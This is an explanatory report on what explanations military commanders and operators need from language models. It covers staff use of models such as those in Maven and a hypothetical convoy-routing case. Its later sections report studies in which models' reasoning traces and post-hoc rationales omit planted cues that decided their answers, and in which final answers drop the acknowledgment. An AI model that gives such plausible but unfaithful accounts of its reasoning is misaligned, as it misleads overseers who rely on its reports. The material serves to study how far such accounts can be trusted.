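# What Explanation Commanders and Operators Need from a Language Model

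## Language models in operations and the meaning of "explanation"

A large language model is a program that continues text. Given a question, instructions and perhaps a few documents, it generates an answer in ordinary language. Armed forces now use these models for staff work such as condensing reports, answering questions about regulations and doctrine (the published principles by which a force operates), and drafting courses of action, which are proposed plans for reaching an objective that a staff usually weighs against alternatives. An operator queries the model and passes on or acts on its output, while a commander makes the decision and is accountable for it. Often neither has time to redo the work, so both need something alongside the output that helps them judge whether and how to act on it. Anything that does this counts as an explanation, whether it is an argument, a citation or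 a percentage.

### How a model answers from its context

The model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Everything in its input for one answer makes up the context: the instructions, the conversation so far, results from software tools, and often passages that a search program has fetched from a document store (retrieval-augmented generation). From this sequence the model computes, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. The software picks a token, usually by a weighted random draw, adds it to the sequence and runs the computation again. For a context c and an answer made of tokens y₁ to yₙ, the probability of the whole answer is a product of these steps:

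P(y₁, …, yₙ | c) = P(y₁ | c) × P(y₂ | c, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | c, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

A model's parameters are the numbers that turn a context into probabilities. Training on very large amounts of text sets these numbers, and in ordinary use they stay fixed afterwards. An answer can therefore draw only on information stored in the parameters during training and information in the context. A report filed this morning can affect the answer only if a person or software puts it in the context.

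No step in this procedure checks the text against the world unless a tool does so and returns the result to the context. The model produces true and false sentences through the same arithmetic, and they read equally well. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) cites HalluLens, a 2025 benchmark on which leading models invented answers to between 27 and 85 percent of short factual questions. Newer models have since replaced those tested, so the percentages are a poor guide to current error rates. The width of the range is more informative, since it suggests that a general reputation for accuracy is little evidence of how accurate a particular model will be on a particular task.

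A language model generates explanations in words the same way it generates answers, token by token from its context. When a user asks why it gave an answer, that context already includes the answer. The reply is therefore a post-hoc rationale, a justification generated after the answer is fixed. Many current models also generate a reasoning trace, or chain of thought, before they answer. This trace can influence the answer because it is in the context, but it may not.

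### Paperwork, policy questions and draft plans

Most military use of language models is office work. In December 2025 the US Department of Defense opened GenAI.mil, a platform that gives its personnel access to commercial models, beginning with Google's Gemini. Emil Michael, the department's chief technology officer, said in June 2026 that there were 1.5 million users, up from 80,000 in December, and that these people, out of a workforce of 3.5 million, were using AI every day (DefenseScoop, *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says*, 2026). The claim of daily use is hard to believe, because two weeks later the department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced that just over 1.6 million people had used the platform at all in its first six months (CDAO, 2026). If both statements were true, nearly everyone who had ever opened GenAI.mil would be a daily user. Michael's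 figure is probably a count of people who have tried it.

By 24 September the department claimed more than 2 million users in a single week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). These figures all come from the department and measure only adoption. In June, Rogelberg (2026, *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off*) noted that less than half the workforce was using AI and that the quality of its output was still an open question.

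Michael also said he was talking about "the average employee" and not the troops of Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East. His example was an annual report to Congress that used to take 200 hours of staff time and now takes five. Other uses are closer to the doctrinal question. In June the CDAO began moving its search tool for more than 50,000 defense policy documents into GenAI.mil. The Army has a chatbot for recruiters, Staff Sgt. Star, which uses a curated set of approved procedures to answer questions such as which waiver an applicant needs. MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* describes both the chatbot and a "Spot Report Agent" that is closer to control-room work. The agent was for the White House task force on the football World Cup, whose members came from the FBI, the Coast Guard and the military. Capt. Ryan Hetrick,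 whose team built it, said that it cut a reporting process from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds, but he gave no figure for how many of the faster reports were accurate.

Command posts use the Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir. It puts drone and satellite imagery, signals intelligence, documents and the positions of friendly forces on one map, and lets a user move from a detected object to a proposed strike on the same screen. All US combatant commands, the headquarters that direct operations, use it, and Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026) reports that it is spreading to logistics, force readiness, supply chains and budgeting. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, estimates that it has roughly 80,000 users, extrapolating from a reported 20,000 in May 2025 and Palantir's claim that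 the number doubles every six months.

Maven is known largely for computer vision models that find and label objects in video, but it also uses language models. CSIS describes tools that analyse documents users upload, assistants that answer questions about the battlefield in plain language, and functions that suggest courses of action. This account draws partly on unpublished Palantir documents and partly on company demonstrations, including one from 2023 that showed capabilities Palantir was still planning. A Pentagon spokesperson supported the general outline in May 2026, telling Breaking Defense that Maven can sift large libraries of intelligence reports and draft summaries or possible courses of action (*‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI*).

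### What is confirmed about the Iran campaign

The war that the United States began against Iran on 28 February 2026 brought these systems to public attention, but some accounts of what they did there are more authoritative than others. Officials have confirmed that the campaign relied on AI, and on Maven in particular. DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* reports that on 11 March Adm. Brad Cooper, head of Central Command, credited "advanced AI tools" without naming any, and said that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot. In May Cameron Stanley, the department's chief digital and AI officer, said the force had used Maven to conduct strikes on 13,000 targets in 38 days.

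The spokesperson who talked to Breaking Defense added that daily use of Maven had at one point reached about 20 billion tokens. Tokens are the units that generative models take in and produce, not mathematical operations, as the article describes them. The figure is therefore good official evidence that such models were used heavily during the campaign. It does not show what they were used for, and the Pentagon declined to give examples.

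The evidence that the language model in question was Claude, made by Anthropic, comes from press reports. The Washington Post reported it in early March. According to Mail.ru's *WP*, a Russian summary of that report, the Pentagon began building Claude into Maven in late 2024 to identify possible targets, track logistics and summarise intelligence from the field. CSIS states outright that Anthropic's models have powered Maven's language functions to date, but cites "reporting" for the use in Iran. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, a commentary from the British defence institute RUSI, also cites reporting for the use in Iran and adds that the degree of human oversight there remains unclear.

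Kane and Chaudhry write that Central Command used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. By contrast, Michael said in an account DefenseScoop carried in June that people still draw up target lists "independent of AI", and that AI helps with the timing of strikes on targets people have selected. The public record does not settle which account is more accurate. The difference matters a good deal for explanation, because a person has to check different things when given a suggested strike time than when given a suggested target.

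In a court filing of 15 June, Stanley, an official testifying under oath, named a different model, xAI's "Grok Gov Model", which eWeek's *Elon Musk's Grok AI Helped Direct 2,000 US Strikes in Iran* links to the campaign. Claude has clearly been present in the department's systems more generally, because the department has been removing it. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the removal followed a dispute over Anthropic's limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and that on 25 September an appeals court allowed it to continue.

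### Four things called "explanation"

Suppose a recruiter asks the Army's chatbot which waiver an applicant needs, gets the name of one, and asks why. That question could mean at least four things, and a good answer to one can be useless for the others.

The recruiter may want to know how the model computed the answer. A complete account, which exists in principle, would include the parameters, the context, and every arithmetic operation on them, but a large model performs billions of operations for each token, too many for anyone to read. Researchers who study the insides of models recover parts of this account. Users can at best work with something much coarser, such as a finding that a particular passage in the context changed the output.

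More likely, the recruiter wants to know why the answer is right. That calls for a justification, for instance that the regulation requires this waiver for a certain medical history and that the applicant has that history. Because a justification is about recruiting rather than the model, anyone with the regulation and the applicant's file can check it without knowing how the model works, and its quality doesn't depend on whether the model or a clerk wrote it.

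Or the recruiter may be asking about provenance, meaning which document and edition the facts came from, who wrote it and when. Provenance does not establish that the document is correct or that the answer follows from it, but it can matter more than anything else. Breaking Defense notes that a strike on the first day of the Iran campaign killed at least 175 people at a school beside a Revolutionary Guard base, reportedly because the intelligence was out of date. Even sound reasoning from that intelligence would have led to the school. RUSI attributes the error to people who failed to keep target data current, not to a machine.

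The remaining reading of "explanation" is how far to trust the answer. Here the recruiter needs to know how often the chatbot is right on questions of this sort, and whether this applicant's case is of that sort. A test record can supply this without an argument or an account of the computation, just as people rely on a weather forecast without following the physics. But knowing that the system was right 95 times out of 100 gives little help to a commander who must defend the decision to take one road and not another.

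Designers of these systems can easily supply only one of the four and assume that is enough. A link to a real regulation looks like an answer to "why?", but the recruiter still has to find out whether the regulation covers the case.

### Faithful and plausible

Explanations in words raise a further difficulty because they can be plausible without being faithful. An explanation is faithful if it reports what actually produced the output, and plausible if a reader finds it convincing. Plausibility depends on the reader, so a new recruiter may accept an explanation that a military lawyer would reject.

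An explanation can be plausible or faithful without being both. The recruiter might have included a guess with the question, such as "probably the medical waiver, but please check." That guess might have led the chatbot to name the medical waiver when it would otherwise have named a different one. If the recruiter then asked why and the chatbot generated a paragraph about medical standards, that explanation would be plausible but unfaithful, because it omits the guess that decided the answer. A note saying that the answer followed the recruiter's guess would be faithful, but it wouldn't persuade anyone that the medical waiver was correct. The recruiter would be better off with the note, because it gives them a reason to look up the rule.

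A faithful explanation can report a bad reason, and an unfaithful one can state the regulation correctly. Faithfulness seems to matter little when someone has the time and documents to check a single answer in full, because they can judge the justification without knowing how the model reached the answer. It matters more when checking is partial. A reader who cannot test every step has to assume that the model would have answered differently had the reasons been different, and an unfaithful explanation gives no ground for that assumption. For example, if the medical history were removed from the applicant's file but the guess stayed in the question, the chatbot may well name the medical waiver again.

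Language models also produce plausible explanations more easily than faithful ones, because their training rewards text that people find good. Kane and Chaudhry see the danger in targeting, where operators may defer too much to articulate recommendations with precise coordinates and a ranked list. A reader can judge plausibility from the text alone, but judging faithfulness requires outside evidence, such as a second run with part of the context removed.

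### The convoy

In a hypothetical case, a logistics officer must route a relief convoy of 30-tonne trucks. The model recommends the northern road, citing a 38-hour-old engineers' report that rates a bridge on that road at 40 tonnes. A 6-hour-old patrol report puts the bridge's limit at 25 tonnes, but the model never received it.

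## What different decision-makers need to know before acting

The logistics officer in the convoy case can accept, reject, or amend the model's recommendation, ask for more information, or refer the matter to the commander, and each choice requires different knowledge.

Rejecting a proposed route requires the least information. A 25-tonne limit on a bridge that 30-tonne trucks must cross is reason enough, even if the rest of the plan is sound. No single fact can justify accepting the route, because the officer has to believe that everything the plan depends on still holds and that the staff knows nothing the model missed. An officer who wants to amend the plan, perhaps by using lighter trucks on the same road, needs to know which constraint produced it. Asking for more information makes sense only if the answer could arrive before the trucks must leave and could change the decision, so "this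 depends on the bridge rating" is more useful than a warning that conditions may have changed. To refer the decision upward, the officer must recognise that the risk is not theirs to take and pass on enough information that the commander doesn't have to start again.

Decision theory gives the choice between accepting and rejecting a simple form. Let p be the probability that the recommendation is right, A the cost of accepting it if it is wrong, and R the cost of rejecting it if it is right. Accepting has the lower expected cost when

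p > A / (A + R)

If a bridge collapsing under the trucks is 19 times as bad as a needless detour, the officer should accept the route only when the probability that the bridge will hold is above 95 percent. If the trucks carry blood for a field hospital and the detour takes six hours, a needless detour does more harm, so a lower probability is enough. The commander usually decides how bad each outcome is, and the model has no information about this unless someone puts it in the context. An explanation is worth reading if it could move the officer's estimate across the threshold or add another option. A paragraph about the good surface of the northern road does neither, even if it is true.

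Cabour, Morales-Forero and colleagues (2021), in *Towards an Explanation Space to Align Humans and Explainable-AI Teamwork*, also start from the task. They want designers to watch people at work before choosing an explanation technique, and to show only information relevant to the task, since more can overload the reader. Their aircraft maintenance case study was still under way, so the paper offers a reasoned design method but no evidence yet that explanations built this way lead to better decisions.

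### Six roles around one system

People other than the officer and the commander may also want an explanation. *Interpretable to Whom?* (Tomsett, Braines and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes six roles around a machine learning system. Creators build or own it. Operators give it inputs and receive its outputs. Executors make decisions based on what operators pass on, so a commander is an executor. Decision-subjects are the people a decision affects, data-subjects are the people whose personal data was used in training, and examiners test, audit or investigate the system. One person can hold several roles. For example, a driver using a navigation app is an operator, an executor and a decision-subject.

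Tomsett and colleagues describe a scenario in which the decision is an order to kill or capture a target whom a system has helped to recognise. Military analysts operate the system, the mission commander decides, and tribunal jurors may later examine the order. The decision-subject is the person identified as the target, who would like to know how to avoid detection. An explanation that serves the tribunal could therefore do harm if the target obtained it, so Tomsett and colleagues suggest different levels of access for different roles.

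Operators need to know that they have asked the right question with the right inputs, and to be able to get further explanation when the commander questions the answer. Sometimes this takes knowledge of the system itself. With a language model, the most useful knowledge is often mundane. For example, an officer who knew that patrol reports reach the document store a day late would call the patrol for current information.

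Commanders need reasons for the particular output, which they weigh against mission success, casualties and collateral damage. Tomsett and colleagues think information about a system's internal workings or training data is unlikely to help commanders much if someone else operates the system. This is persuasive for a model's parameters, but it goes too far if it includes known blind spots, such as the delay in patrol reports. A commander who is accountable for the convoy would want to know about that delay.

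Examiners, who investigate past decisions, need the most. The system must either have stored its outputs and explanations or be able to regenerate them exactly. Examiners may also want to try altered inputs, which requires the system to respond as it would have at the time. Regeneration is unreliable with a language model because the software usually draws tokens at random and suppliers often replace models. Storage is safer, and the law may require it in some settings.

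Tomsett and colleagues derived the roles by discussing scenarios, and they call the scheme a first draft. They worked at IBM and Cardiff University with US Army and British defence funding. The scheme is a good checklist of who might ask for an explanation, but nobody tested it on commanders.

### Layers for different readers

If each role gets a separately written explanation, the versions may disagree. *Explainable AI for Intelligence Augmentation in Multi-Domain Operations* (Preece and Cerutti, 2019) proposes a single package with three layers, from which each reader takes what they need. Traceability ties the explanation to what happened inside the model. Justification links features of the input to the output in terms a person can follow. Assurance refers to policies or other requirements and is meant to give confidence that the system does the right thing in general.

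In the paper's example, software monitoring a marketplace through street cameras detects what looks like sudden violence. The system then retrieves recent audio from the same place and finds rhythmic chanting. An experienced person with local knowledge recognises a harmless dance ritual. Traceability here means marking the movements and sounds that mattered. If a machine inferred that this was a dance, justification explains how those movements and sounds support the inference. Assurance means showing that the system considered both the harmless and the aggressive reading. This is looser than the paper's definition of assurance, which referred to policy, but it is probably closer to what a commander wants before sending troops into a market.

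The link between layers is the important part of the design because it ties the justification to the trace of what the model did. A language model asked for its reasons generates text that resembles the justification layer but isn't connected to any trace. It can generate a paragraph of assurance just as easily. This may be enough for an operator who can check the regulation or the map, but it doesn't help an examiner who wants to know what produced the output.

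### Before, during and after the decision

The same person also needs different things at different times. *Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology* (2023), a report from CERRE, a European research centre on regulation, separates explanations given to developers during design and testing from those given to people before a decision, while a system is running, and after a decision. It covers civilian law, with examples such as a bank officer deciding whether to report a suspicious customer, but the distinction fits military work well.

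Before a decision, the explanation must help someone choose fairly quickly, so it has to leave things out. CERRE warns that too much information makes an explanation less useful. For the convoy, the explanation should include the bridge rating and its age, but probably not the weather.

Once the trucks are moving, the commander needs to know only whether the plan still works or they should intervene. Ideally, the system sends nothing until something the plan depends on changes, then sends one line describing the change. An ordinary chatbot cannot do this, because its answer doesn't change until someone runs the model again. If the patrol report reaches the document store an hour after departure, the commander gets no alert unless other software monitors the store and connects the new report to the old recommendation.

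Afterwards there is time for detail, and the explanation serves to challenge or defend what people did. It must then describe the information available at the time. If an investigator asks the model the original question a week later and the search now retrieves the patrol report, the model may well recommend the southern road. That answer would not explain why it recommended the northern one before.

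### What the system is doing, why, and what it expects

Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory have worked out in most detail what an operator needs before and during an action. Their Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency model, or SAT, dates from 2014 and adapts the engineer Mica Endsley's account of how people keep track of a changing situation. Bhaskara (2017), in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact on Key* Human-Autonomy Teaming Variables, a review for Australia's defence science organisation, illustrates that account with a pilot. The pilot sees three enemy aircraft, understands from their positions what they are trying to do, and predicts whether they will attack. SAT lists what a machine "agent" (a robot or planning program) should display so that its operator can do the same with the agent itself:

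- Level 1 is what the agent is doing: its current state, goals and plan. For the convoy, "take the northern road at 0600".
- Level 2 is why, including the constraints it considered. "It is the shortest route, and the engineers rate the bridge at 40 tonnes."
- Level 3 is what it expects to happen, how likely success is, and how uncertain it is about both. "Arrival by 1100. The bridge rating is 38 hours old and may have changed."

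The levels can be provided separately. In an urgent situation, an operator may need only the proposed action and its predicted outcome, as Chen and colleagues acknowledged when they introduced the model.

An agent's reasons are especially useful when an operator needs to amend its plan. In *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness*, Chen and colleagues (2018) describe an agent that reports planning around three constraints. The operator knows from an intelligence report that one of them no longer matters and tells the agent to drop it. Without the agent's reasons, the operator could not have noticed that the plan was worse than it needed to be.

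### Adding one level at a time

Researchers have tested SAT by showing people more or less of this information and measuring how well they use the agent's advice. The agents were simulated robots and planners, not language models. The researchers designed their displays, so participants could generally assume that the stated reasons were the ones behind the advice. A language model's stated reasons may not be the ones behind its advice, so the results below are best read as showing what explanations can do under good conditions.

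*Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado and colleagues, 2016) reports the best-known experiment. College students directed uncrewed vehicles on simulated missions, and for each mission the agent offered a preferred plan and an alternative. Each student completed eight missions with each of three displays. One showed only the plans, another added the agent's reasons, and a third also added its projections and uncertainties, such as not knowing how fog would affect a vehicle's speed. Outside information, such as the commander's intent or new intelligence, made the preferred plan wrong in three of every eight missions, as it could for the convoy officer.

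When the preferred plan was right, adding reasons raised the share of people accepting it by 11 points, to 87 percent. Adding uncertainty information brought it to 89 percent, which Bhaskara treats as no different from 87 percent. Acceptance rates alone don't show how well people judged the recommendations, since someone who accepted every one would score 100 percent on this measure and still get three missions in eight wrong. Participants' ability to tell good recommendations from bad ones is a better measure, and it was highest with the fullest display. Their workload and response times did not rise.

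Later work complicated this. Stowers and colleagues repeated the experiment with projections and uncertainty on separate displays. Performance was again best with everything shown, but people took significantly longer to respond. Bhaskara also notes that their 2016 account left out the statistics needed to judge the acceptance rates. An earlier study by Helldin and colleagues had found that displaying sensor accuracy and uncertainty helped people classify targets but slowed their decisions and increased their workload. But *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, a systematic review, lists studies in which more transparent displays made people faster, for instance at starting evasive manoeuvres with drones. Whether explanation slows people down seems to depend on how much of it they have to read and how the display presents it.

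Uncertainty information is not always useful. Selkowitz and colleagues had people monitor a simulated robot that carried supplies for an infantry squad. Participants understood the robot's reasoning and predicted its next state best when they saw its projections as well as its reasons. Showing them its uncertainty too did not improve their understanding further. But participants only watched the robot and answered questions about it. They didn't have to accept or reject a plan, which is when doubt about the plan should matter most.

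The experiment closest to the convoy involved an agent called RoboLeader, which suggested route changes to people guiding a line of robotic vehicles. Wright and colleagues compared a bare suggestion with one that gave a reason ("Dense Fog ahead") and one that also gave the age of the report ("1 hour"). When participants knew little about the alternative route, the reason made them less likely to accept RoboLeader's suggestions uncritically, and their choices improved. Adding the age of the report removed the benefit. Chen and colleagues suspect that people didn't know what to make of it, since fog reported an hour ago may or may not have lifted. In a second experiment, where participants had information about both routes, reasons didn't help anyone much, and they worsened the performance of people who had described themselves as prone to complacency.

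A convoy officer needs to know how old a report is, so the language model should state its age. It should also mention relevant events since the report, because "38 hours old" only gives the officer a number to interpret. Adding that a patrol has crossed the bridge since then gives them a reason to make a call.

More recent studies leave open whether fuller explanations help people catch errors. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, a study by Gegoff and colleagues, people accepted 94 percent of correct recommendations with high transparency and 88 percent with medium transparency, but transparency had no overall effect on how often they rejected wrong ones. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) had 131 students judge 200 recommendations each, three quarters of them correct.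 Showing how the agent had made its calculations and what outcomes it predicted made people faster and more accurate and lowered their reported workload. But Tatasciore and colleagues also cite their own earlier experiments, in which fuller explanations made people more inclined to agree in general, and one led by Bhaskara in which people became worse at rejecting bad advice.

There is fairly good evidence that giving reasons helps people accept sound advice, but the evidence is mixed on whether it helps them reject unsound advice. Help with rejecting unsound advice is usually more valuable to a commander. The student participants were choosing between simulated plans and had nothing like a commander's experience or responsibility, so there is no strong reason to expect the exact percentages to carry over to commanders.

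### Why this road rather than that one?

The students in the Mercado experiment always had an alternative plan in front of them, which may have helped them more than the experiment's designers intended. Tim Miller, a computer scientist, reviewed research on explanation in philosophy and psychology and found that people usually ask contrastive questions, "why this rather than that?", though they often leave the alternative unsaid. Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019), in *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, a review for the US defence research agency DARPA, recommend Miller's survey and list contrastive reasoning among the standard topics in the philosophy of explanation.

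A commander who asks "why the northern road?" might mean "why not the southern road?", "why not wait a day?", or "why not use helicopters?" The explanation would be distance for the first question, the urgency of the supplies for the second, and the number of available aircraft for the third.

Contrasts also make explanations shorter. If both roads are paved, the answer can leave out paving and give only how the roads differ. Mueller and colleagues, drawing on linguistics, add that explaining something listeners already understand can suggest that they have misunderstood it. Telling a transport officer that heavy trucks need strong bridges may make them look for a complication that isn't there.

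Contrastive explanation suits staff planning because the staff has usually listed several courses of action, so the software doesn't have to guess which alternative to compare with its answer. But a comparison leaves out whatever the options have in common. If both roads cross the same river on bridges that the enemy can reach, "the northern road is two hours faster" is accurate but omits the main danger. An explanation that argues both for and against the model's answer (a dual explanation) can include that danger. Miller's findings are about how people explain things to each other, so they are a good guide to what a commander is likely to ask but weaker evidence about what leads to a good decision.

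### How intelligence analysts explain their judgments

Commanders took advice they couldn't fully check long before language models, and intelligence agencies have written rules for giving it. The main ones in the United States are Intelligence Community Directives 203, on analytic standards, and 206, on sourcing. The Director of National Intelligence issued the versions described here in 2015. They govern analysis from the intelligence agencies, not a logistics staff's routing advice, but commanders can't fully check either kind.

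Directive 203 requires analysts to describe the quality of their sources, separate reported information from assumptions and judgments, consider alternatives, and say how a judgment differs from earlier ones. It also defines probability words using seven ranges. "Likely" or "probable" means 55 to 80 percent, "very likely" 80 to 95, and "almost certain" 95 to 99. Analysts express confidence separately, based on how good the basis for the judgment is, and may not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. Directive 206 requires citations for the sources behind a product. It also provides for descriptions of what affects a source's credibility and summaries of the sources' overall strength.

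An analyst following these rules might write: "The bridge will probably carry 30-tonne trucks. Our confidence is low, because we have only one engineers' report, which is 38 hours old. We assume no damage since." "Probably" here means at most 80 percent, and the commander needs 95 percent given the consequences described earlier, so the convoy should not leave until someone has checked the bridge. The commander also knows from the stated assumption that the check should look for damage since the report.

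A language model can produce those sentences with little trouble. How much they are worth coming from a model varies from rule to rule.

Sourcing carries over best from human analysts to language models. Software can list every document it placed in the context, with dates and origins, more completely than an analyst could from memory. But the list alone doesn't show which documents mattered, whereas an analyst who cites a report is vouching that they relied on it. Stated assumptions also carry over fairly well. An assumption such as "no damage since the report" is worth checking whether an analyst or a model wrote it, even if it played no part in producing the recommendation.

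A model can follow the convention for probability words, using "likely" exactly when its own estimate falls between 55 and 80 percent, but that estimate can still be wrong. Analysts can be badly calibrated too, and the remedy for both is to compare past estimates with what happened. In an ordinary chat, a model cannot follow the rule about explaining changes of judgment unless yesterday's answer is in the context, because it otherwise has no information that it recommended the other road. Two runs on identical reports may also differ because the model samples its words at random.

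An analyst and a model differ most when the commander calls with questions. An analyst can say "I never saw a patrol report" or "I was rushed and didn't look", from memory and with a career at stake. A model can only offer a post-hoc rationale, which may be correct, particularly if the context lists the documents, but isn't testimony about what happened earlier. The officer can, however, add the patrol report and run the model again from the start, or run it several times with and without the report. This kind of comparison isn't possible with an analyst, who can't forget a document on request. It requires time and a record of what the model received.

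### The smallest useful explanation

The following table is the author's synthesis, applied to the convoy. The times are illustrative.

| Role | Question | Time available | Smallest useful explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator, before passing on the answer | Did the model have the right reports, and is there anything newer? | Minutes | The reports behind the answer with their dates, and the fact that would overturn it |
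| Commander, before deciding | Why this road rather than the other, and what could make it the wrong choice? | One or two minutes | The main difference between the roads, the weakest assumption, and how likely it is to hold |
| Commander or operator, during the move | Does the plan still hold? | Seconds | An alert naming the fact that has changed and the part of the route it affects |
| Drivers, as decision-subjects | What risk are we taking, and when do we turn back? | A short briefing | The bridge limit the plan assumes, and what to do if the sign or the bridge looks different |
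| Examiner, afterwards | What did the officer and commander know, and was it reasonable to act on it? | Days to months | The stored output and explanation, with the reports, instructions and model version of that day |
| Creator, during testing | In which situations does the system recommend unsafe routes, and why? | Weeks | Failed cases with their full inputs, grouped by cause |

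## The model's own account of its reasoning

The quickest way to look into why the model chose the northern road is to read its own account. The screen may show reasoning above the recommendation, and the officer can always type "why?" underneath. Both give fluent reasons within seconds, but how much those reasons reveal depends on when the model generated them and from what.

### Trace, summary and rationale

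A reasoning trace precedes the answer and becomes part of its context, so it can change the answer. If c is the original context, r the trace and y the answer, the software first samples r from P(r | c) and then y from P(y | c, r). Because the second step also includes c, the answer can depend directly on c and only slightly on r. For example, the trace for the convoy might compare the two roads at length even though a line in the instructions saying that the commander prefers the northern road had already determined the answer.

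OpenAI, Google and Anthropic give users what appear to be summaries instead of the raw reasoning traces, according to *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026). The supplier could reword or delete a summary without changing the model's recommendation. The summary reflects the model's computation only through the trace, so a reader can lose information twice, once when the trace omits something that mattered and again when the summary omits something in the trace.

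A model generates a post-hoc rationale after it has given its answer, and nothing in the procedure makes it inspect its earlier computation. It still has the same parameters and usually the same documents, so it may be able to make a good guess, as a colleague with the same file could guess why an officer chose a route. If the software has removed the reasoning trace from the conversation by then, the model cannot use the trace in its rationale.

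*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a small case in which a model guessed wrong about its own reasoning. Researchers examined the internal state of Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, while it added 36 and 59. Part of the computation resembled a lookup table for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. When the researchers asked how it had reached the answer, the model described the school method of adding the digits and carrying the one.

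Barez and colleagues think such gaps come from the way these models compute. A model runs many calculations in parallel, and several may lead to the same answer, but a written explanation has to give reasons one after another and usually gives only one line of reasoning. The researchers acknowledge that much of the evidence for this comes from smaller models.

### Planting a cue

Nobody can compare a trace with the whole computation behind an answer, so researchers test faithfulness indirectly. The most common test plants a cause and checks whether the trace reports it:

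1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a cue that points to a wrong option, such as a remark that a professor favours C.
3. Keep the cases in which the answer moved to C, since the cue probably caused the change.
4. Check whether the trace gives the cue as a reason. The share of kept cases in which it does is the disclosure rate.

Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. In one version, they reordered the options in the prompt's worked examples so that the right answer always had the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that letter on new questions, and accuracy fell by as much as 36 percent. Barez and colleagues recount that the explanations never mentioned the pattern and justified whichever option the model had picked. Both models are long obsolete, so the result is best read as proof that a detailed argument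 can omit what decided the answer.

In 2025 Anthropic ran a similar test, with six kinds of cue, on newer models trained to reason at length before answering. *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* reports that when a cue had changed the answer, the trace mentioned the cue about 25 percent of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 percent for DeepSeek-R1. Unfaithful traces also tended to be longer than faithful ones, so a reader shouldn't take thoroughness as a sign of faithfulness.

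*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports the widest test of this kind so far. It covered 12 reasoning models with published parameters, and the cue changed the answer in 10,276 of 35,856 attempts. Disclosure rates ranged from 39.7 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's size was a poor predictor of its rate. DeepSeek-R1, the only model in both studies, scored 74.8 percent, almost double the figure Anthropic reported. To explain the difference, Young suggests that his cues were more explicit, that the supplier may have updated the model, and that he counted acknowledgments more generously. A disclosure rate therefore depends on the test as well as the model, so a single published figure is a poor basis for choosing a system.

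Disclosure also depended on the kind of cue. Traces disclosed the cue's influence 79.4 percent of the time when it was an answer key obtained through unauthorised access, 53.9 percent when it was a professor's opinion, and 35.5 percent when it was an answer the model had supposedly given before. This should worry a headquarters, because staff prompts rarely contain anything like the answer key but often contain a senior officer's preference or the previous shift's recommendation, which resemble the two cues that were disclosed less often.

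The result for the professor is more encouraging under a second scoring method, which accepted any mention of the expert's opinion and gave 97.3 percent. Most of the traces that did not attribute the answer to the professor apparently still mentioned the professor. An operator who notices that the trace repeats the commander's preference has a reason to be suspicious, even if the stated reasons are distances and bridge ratings.

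But the operator has to see the trace. In a rougher keyword count, Young found the cue mentioned in about 87.5 percent of traces but only 28.6 percent of final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model, the figures were 93 percent and zero. He suggests the models systematically suppress the acknowledgment. A simpler explanation is that final answers are short and leave out most of the working. Either way, a user who sees only the answer will usually miss the warning, and the study did not test whether a summary would preserve it.

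A short calculation shows what a clean trace is worth. Let q be the share of answers that a cue decides and d the disclosure rate, and assume that traces never blame a cue that had no effect. If the trace doesn't blame the cue, the probability that the cue decided the answer anyway is

q(1 − d) / (1 − qd)

A reasoning trace is better evidence that the commander's stated preference decided an answer than that it didn't. Suppose the preference decides three answers in ten, and traces cite it as the reason only when it did. A trace that cites the preference then shows the officer that it decided the answer. If traces disclose the preference in 25 percent of the answers it decides, a trace that doesn't cite it lowers the probability that it decided the answer only from 30 to 24 percent. With a disclosure rate of 70 percent, close to the average in Young's study, the probability falls to 11 percent.

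These tests are also limited because they follow only one planted cause. Barez and colleagues cite other researchers' warning that the tests can overstate unfaithfulness, and add that a high disclosure rate would not show that the other steps in the trace mattered.

### Cutting and altering the trace

Researchers can also test whether the answer depends on the trace at all. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, cut traces off after each sentence and made the model answer at once. If the model always gives the same answer after one sentence as after six, the other five probably didn't affect it. They also inserted mistakes. One problem stated that 30 percent of a population own a television and 24 percent of those owners have at least four. The model had correctly multiplied the two to get 7.2 percent. When the researchers changed 24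 to 20 in the trace, the model calculated 6 percent, which was not among the options, and changed its answer from 7.2 percent to another option, so it was clearly using the trace on this problem.

How much the answer depended on the trace varied widely between tasks. The trace changed the answer less than 10 percent of the time on three sets of fairly easy science questions, but more than 60 percent of the time on algebra word problems. Larger models depended on it less. On seven of the eight tasks, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer after reasoning more often than one with 175 billion. This is probably because a capable model can answer an easy question without working it out in text. If so, traces should be most informative on questions that are hard for the model in use, and the trace for a routine regulation query may have had very little effect on the answer.

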